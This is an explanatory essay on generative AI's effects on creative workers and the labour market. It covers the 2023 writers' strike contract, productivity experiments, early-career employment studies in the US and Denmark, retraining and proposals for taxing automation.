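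Campaigners often quote a 2024 projection by CISAC, an international body for the societies that collect royalties, that AI would put 24% of music creators' income at risk by 2028. CISAC's members have an interest in the result, and nobody can check the projection against real payments until the projection period is over.

Some evidence also points to gains. In *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art* (2024), Eric Zhou and Dokyun Lee studied more than 4 million works by over 50,000 users of an online art platform. Artists who adopted image generators posted 25% more work over time, and their pictures became 50% more likely to receive a "favorite" per view. However, the average novelty of their work declined, and favorites are not income. In the freelance data, demand for people to build AI chatbots nearly tripled, but a translator would have to change careers to benefit.

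*Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI*, Makridis's summary of a 2026 study of artists' employment, describes a shift in creative work toward more output and more rounds of revision. Artists' hours could then rise before their pay does, and an evaluator who looked only at annual income would miss the fall in hourly pay. Makridis expects the later division of gains to depend on governance and rights, including reliable ways to prove that a person made a work. Such proof would be most useful to artists whose buyers care whether a person made the work, as the experts in the painting experiments did.

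### What the Hollywood writers won

Solaiman et al. name the agreement that ended the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike as a possible precedent for protecting creative workers. The Writers Guild of America reached the deal with the studios that September, and the strike lasted 148 days. Under the contract, AI cannot count as a writer, and AI-generated text cannot count as source material. The second rule protects pay as well as credit. Writers can receive less for adapting or rewriting existing material than for an original script, so without this rule, a studio might have generated a rough draft and hired a writer at the lower rate to fix it.

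A writer may use AI if the company agrees, but the company cannot require it. The company must also tell writers if any material it gives them came from AI. The two sides did not settle whether studios could train AI on writers' scripts, but the guild reserved the right to argue that such training breaks the contract or the law.

These terms protect writers who have been hired, but they don't require studios to order as many scripts as before. The contract's minimum staffing rules for many television series, which don't mention AI, may do more to preserve the number of jobs. Later in 2023, the Hollywood actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, secured rules on consent and payment for digital replicas of performers. Video game performers, many of them voice actors, went on strike over AI in 2024 and approved a contract with consent and disclosure rules the following year.

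The writers' contract ran until May 1, 2026, so its AI terms came up for negotiation again after less than three years. This helps writers when the technology changes quickly, provided their union can still threaten a strike. Most illustrators, translators and novelists have no comparable power. They usually work as independent contractors, whom US antitrust law generally prevents from bargaining together over what they charge.

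## Jobs, wages and productivity: what to measure and what the measurements show

For the economy as a whole, Solaiman et al. ask whether AI will create jobs or displace workers on a large scale. They suggest running short-term experiments on how a system changes workers' productivity and, over the longer term, tracking unemployment, pay for a given skill, class divisions, the cost of services, and the types of jobs that appear and disappear. An experiment can isolate the effect of AI within weeks but covers only a few tasks. The long-term indicators cover far more people, but many things besides AI affect them.

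### A productivity experiment

The framework's short-term evidence comes from Noy and Zhang (2023), *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. The two MIT economists recruited college-educated professionals online, including marketers, grant writers and managers, and gave each two writing tasks typical of their occupation, such as a press release or a delicate email. Between the tasks, a randomly chosen half learned to use ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and could use it for the second task. The other half signed up for an unrelated program so that both groups had the same inconvenience. Experienced people from the same occupations graded the results from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used ChatGPT.

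In the final version, with 453 participants, Noy and Zhang report that access to ChatGPT cut the average time by 40% and raised quality by 18%. Weak writers gained most, as participants with low grades on the first task improved by one or two points on the second and finished about ten minutes sooner. Those with high grades saved time but kept roughly the same grade.

To combine speed and quality, the working paper measures productivity as earnings per minute. Under one of the payment schemes, participants earned a bonus of $1 for each grade point. On average, those without ChatGPT scored about 3.8 points in 27 minutes, and those with access to it scored about 4.5 points in 17 minutes:

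$3.80 ÷ 27 = 14 cents a minute

$4.50 ÷ 17 = 26 cents a minute

That is an increase of about 88%, most of which came from speed. The shorter time alone would have raised earnings to 22 cents a minute, and the better grade alone to 17 cents.

An employer's need for writers depends on how much writing it orders once writing gets cheaper, which the experiment didn't measure. Suppose a company orders 1,000 press releases a month. At 27 minutes each they take 450 hours, and at 17 minutes they take 283. If the company still orders 1,000, it needs 37% fewer hours. If the lower cost leads it to order about 1,590, it needs as many hours as before, and beyond that it needs extra writers. Noy and Zhang think demand could grow this much for programming but are less sure about advertising. Pay also depends on who can do the remaining work. Checking a chatbot's code may require an expert, whose wages could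 rise, or only basic knowledge, in which case many more people could compete for the job.

The participants added little of their own. A third of those with access to ChatGPT reported submitting its first answer unedited, and those who did edit spent only about three minutes on it. Their work earned no higher grades than raw ChatGPT output, so the result looks less like augmentation than the headline figures suggest. But the tasks were short and generic, and required neither precise facts nor knowledge of a particular company. Noy and Zhang expected people to contribute more in real jobs and the gains to be smaller.

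### What totals and averages hide

Even a complete count of jobs can miss a large change in the kinds of work people do. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Technological Change* (2022), the economist David Autor describes task polarization, the growth of high-wage and low-wage work while middle-wage work shrinks. Computers were good at tasks that programmers could write down as rules, such as bookkeeping and much factory work, many of which paid middling wages. They were much worse at high-wage work such as managing a team and low-wage work such as cleaning hotel rooms.

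A town with 1,000 jobs shows how polarization can escape notice:

| Type of job | Annual pay | Jobs before | Jobs after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-wage | $30,000 | 300 | 360 |
| Middle-wage | $50,000 | 400 | 280 |
| High-wage | $100,000 | 300 | 360 |

Total employment hasn't changed, and average pay has risen from $59,000 to $60,800. But 120 middle-wage jobs have disappeared, and a bookkeeper who lost one may now be cleaning rooms for $20,000 less. An evaluator needs to follow individual workers as well as jobs, because the table could look the same if every bookkeeper had retired and young people had filled the new jobs.

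Generative AI may not repeat this pattern. It learns from examples, so it can do writing and analysis that nobody could reduce to explicit rules, and much of that work pays well. Autor therefore treats the effect of AI as highly uncertain.

The framework's evidence on wages is *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022), by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. They divided American workers into 500 groups by characteristics such as education, age and sex, and estimated how much of each group's work machines had taken over between 1980 and 2016. The groups that lost the most work specialized in routine tasks in rapidly automating industries. Their relative wage declines account for 50–70% of the changes in the US wage structure. Acemoglu and Restrepo also explain how automation can greatly increase inequality while adding only modestly to productivity. A machine that is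 slightly cheaper than a worker saves the firm little, but the worker still loses the job.

Solaiman et al. cite Choi and Kang (2019) and Levine (2019), who disagree about whether technology creates more jobs than it destroys. The hopeful argument is that automation lowers prices, so customers can spend more on other things, and that new technology creates occupations nobody had planned for. The pessimistic argument is that displaced workers may lack the skills for these occupations, or that machines may take over the new tasks too. Both arguments are coherent, and theory alone can't settle which effect is larger. The framework's long-term sources all predate ChatGPT. They explain what to look for but don't measure generative AI's effects.

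### Unemployment, layoffs and labor's share

The US unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, which shows no sign of mass displacement four years after ChatGPT's release, but the rate counts only people who are looking for work. Rainey (2026) explains in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that it fell that month because people left the labor force, which had shrunk by a million in a year. The rate misses a graduate who gives up looking and goes back to university, and an illustrator who loses half of her commissions still counts as employed. Hourly wages rose by 3% over the year, less than inflation at 3.7%, but the average doesn't show whether workers exposed to AI did worse than others.

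Layoffs that employers blame on AI seem like more direct evidence. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 75,321 announced job cuts in the United States in November (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (CFi.CN, 2026), a Chinese summary of the figures, reports that employers attributed 20,992 of these cuts to AI, and 142,393 in the first eleven months of the year. The eleven-month figure was 160% higher than a year earlier. Announced cuts for all reasons fell by 41% over the same period, according to *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (Inland News Today, 2026).

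These numbers are a poor measure of displacement. November's AI count was more than 16 times October's, but AI's ability to do people's jobs did not grow that much in a month. A few large announcements can produce such a jump, and some of the cuts are planned for later years. Some employers may prefer to tell investors about AI than about weak sales, while others may avoid mentioning AI for fear of bad publicity, so the count isn't a reliable upper or lower limit. It is also small compared with the well over a million people US employers lay off or dismiss in a typical month.

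Labor's share of income, the part of economic output that goes to workers as pay and benefits, could show whether owners are capturing the gains. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at about 54% for nonfarm businesses in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. This low share is consistent with AI shifting income toward owners, but the share had been falling since about 2000, and economists also blame earlier automation, foreign competition and the growing power of large companies.

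### Young Americans in exposed jobs

The clearest warning in the recent evidence is about people starting their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records from ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month, up to June 2026. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI and divided them into five groups.

Their main exposure score comes from *GPTs are GPTs*, by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, and estimates how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could help someone do in half the time or less:

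exposure = E1 + 0.5 × E2

E1 is the share of tasks for which the model alone would be enough, and E2 is the share that would also need extra software. An occupation with ten tasks, three of the first kind and four of the second, would score 0.5. The score measures how much of the work AI could help with, whether or not anyone in the occupation uses it.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no economy-wide displacement, since total employment at these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed group. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89 workers instead of 110 for every 100 at the start). The gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers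 showed no comparable gap.

Firms mostly produced this gap by hiring fewer young people, without dismissing more of them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising where they used it more as an aid. This pattern is the study's best evidence that AI plays a part, because most rival explanations don't predict it.

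It is still unclear how much of the gap is due to AI. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for education, the estimated fall in the most exposed group relative to the least exposed one shrank from 18 to 9 percentage points. It is hard to know which figure is better. If something unrelated to AI hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, the adjustment correctly removes that effect. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that universities teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

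The gap is also much smaller in the national American Community Survey, where young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs fell by 2.2 points relative to the least exposed between 2022 and 2024, with a margin of error that includes zero. The comparable fall in the payroll records was 13.2 points. In *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), a summary of the results, Brynjolfsson and colleagues trace the difference mainly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey. The difference is a good reason not to apply the 19% to all young Americans, though it doesn't make the payroll figures wrong.

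### Danish workers who use chatbots

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, examined whether people who use chatbots at work have fared differently from similar people who don't. In late 2024, they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 exposed occupations such as journalism, accounting and software development. They linked the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours, then compared how the earnings of users and non-users changed after ChatGPT's release. For example, if users' pay had risen by 5% and non-users' by 4%, they would have estimated the effect as one percentage point.

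The actual difference was close to zero, and the results rule out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 2% in either direction. This held even for daily users and people who reported large productivity gains. The finding is easier to reconcile with Noy and Zhang's experiment because 85% of users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, so they could finish some work sooner without working fewer hours.

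Humlum and Vestergaard also found that early-career employment had declined in Danish occupations exposed to AI, as in the United States. But workplaces that encouraged chatbot use had not cut junior jobs more than other workplaces. This fits poorly with the simplest explanation of the American decline, that firms adopt AI and stop hiring beginners.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out several weaknesses in such comparisons. Firms that adopt AI may already be doing better than others, which could hide losses. A firm without AI may stop hiring because it expects to need fewer people soon, or because it loses customers to a competitor that uses AI. In both cases AI reduces employment in the comparison group, so the study would underestimate the effect. The Danish records also end in December 2024, before the American gap reached its present size and before AI agents could do long tasks.

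### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "exposed". Brynjolfsson and colleagues group people by occupation, so a software developer counts as exposed even at a company that bans chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard group workers by whether they use AI, but only within exposed occupations. A change that affected every software developer equally would show up in the American comparison but not the Danish one. Both results can therefore be right, and neither gives the total effect of AI on jobs.

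The other difficulty is separating AI's effect from other changes in the same period. The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and critics of the American study blame these increases for much of the fall in hiring. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for how strongly each occupation responds to interest rates, the 18-point fall hardly changed. Their adjustment is based on how occupations responded before 2020, which mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may understate the effect of interest rates on office work. Still, interest rates alone are a weak explanation, because the gap has widened for more than three years and kept growing after rates had peaked.

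Remote work is harder to rule out as an explanation. Lambert and Schindler (2026) found that accounting for it considerably weakened the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. Many exposed jobs can be done at home, and managers may be reluctant to train beginners remotely. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not find this weakening in the payroll records, even when they followed the same method as closely as they could. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job postings, so the choice of data probably matters.

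The pandemic also distorted the starting point. Young people's employment in the jobs most exposed to AI rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs until mid-2020, then fell by about 30. About 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise, so AI might help to explain only the other 17.

The evidence is good enough to conclude that AI had not caused mass unemployment in the United States by late 2026. It also makes it plausible that AI has affected junior hiring, though the size of the effect is very uncertain.

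### Retraining, labor law and a say for workers

Solaiman et al. suggest several ways to reduce the harm. Retraining can work. In *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022), Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomized trials of US programs that prepare low-wage workers for jobs in a particular industry, and found large and lasting gains in earnings. But these programs screen applicants carefully and train them for jobs that employers are trying to fill. A mid-career translator has more income to replace than a low-wage worker, and nobody can be sure which jobs will remain unaffected by AI for long enough to repay the cost of training.

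Labor law usually protects people who already have a job. US companies with at least 100 employees generally have to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, but this doesn't help graduates they never hire. Workers can also help decide which systems a company introduces and how. Since 2021, German works councils, which employees elect, have had the right to bring in an expert at the employer's expense when they have to assess AI. A council may be able to stop a tool from being used to monitor staff, or get the company to use it for the tasks people like least, but it has less power to make the company keep hiring.

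### Taxing automation

The framework cites Vincent Ooi and Glendon Goh (2018), who examine the automation tax as a tool of labor policy. Suppose a government taxes layoffs that firms attribute to automation at 20% of a year's pay for each job, and an insurer replaces 40 claims clerks who each earn $50,000. The insurer owes $10,000 per job, or $400,000 in total, which the government can spend on retraining. If the software costs $500,000 a year, the insurer saves a net $1.5 million a year in wages and will go ahead anyway. If the software costs $1.9 million a year, the insurer saves only $100,000 a year and would need four years to recover the tax, so it may well keep the clerks.

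Robert Atkinson of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that generally favors new technology, argues in *The Case Against Taxing Robots* (2019) that productivity growth is the main source of higher living standards and that a tax on automation would slow it. Atkinson also argues that past automation did not cause lasting mass unemployment, and that governments should help displaced workers directly instead of discouraging investment.

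The best reply to Atkinson's point about productivity is that governments already influence the choice between workers and machines. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Restrepo estimate that the United States taxes labor at more than 25% and investment in equipment and software at only about 5%. Because of this difference, a firm may automate a job that a person could do at nearly the same cost, as the insurer does with the expensive software, with little gain to society. This supports equal tax treatment of labor and equipment more strongly than it supports a charge on layoffs.

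A layoff charge would also be easy to avoid. The insurer could pay $200,000 by blaming poor sales for half of the job cuts, or pay nothing by waiting for clerks to leave and not replacing them. A new competitor that never employed clerks wouldn't pay either. If AI mainly reduces the hiring of young people, as the American payroll records suggest, the charge wouldn't cover most of the effect it was meant to address. It also wouldn't cover lost freelance work.

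Governments have been cautious about taxing robots. The European Parliament rejected a robot tax in February 2017. Later that year, South Korea announced a cut in its tax break for investment in automation. Newspapers called this the first robot tax, although it was a smaller subsidy and not a charge per job. In October 2025, Senate staff working for Bernie Sanders proposed a robot tax on large corporations.

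Any tax based on layoffs would need better records of why firms cut jobs. In March 2025, New York State began asking employers who give notice of mass layoffs whether automation was a reason, and in the first months none said it was. In November 2025, US senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would require large companies to report the jobs they cut because of AI and the vacancies they decided not to fill.
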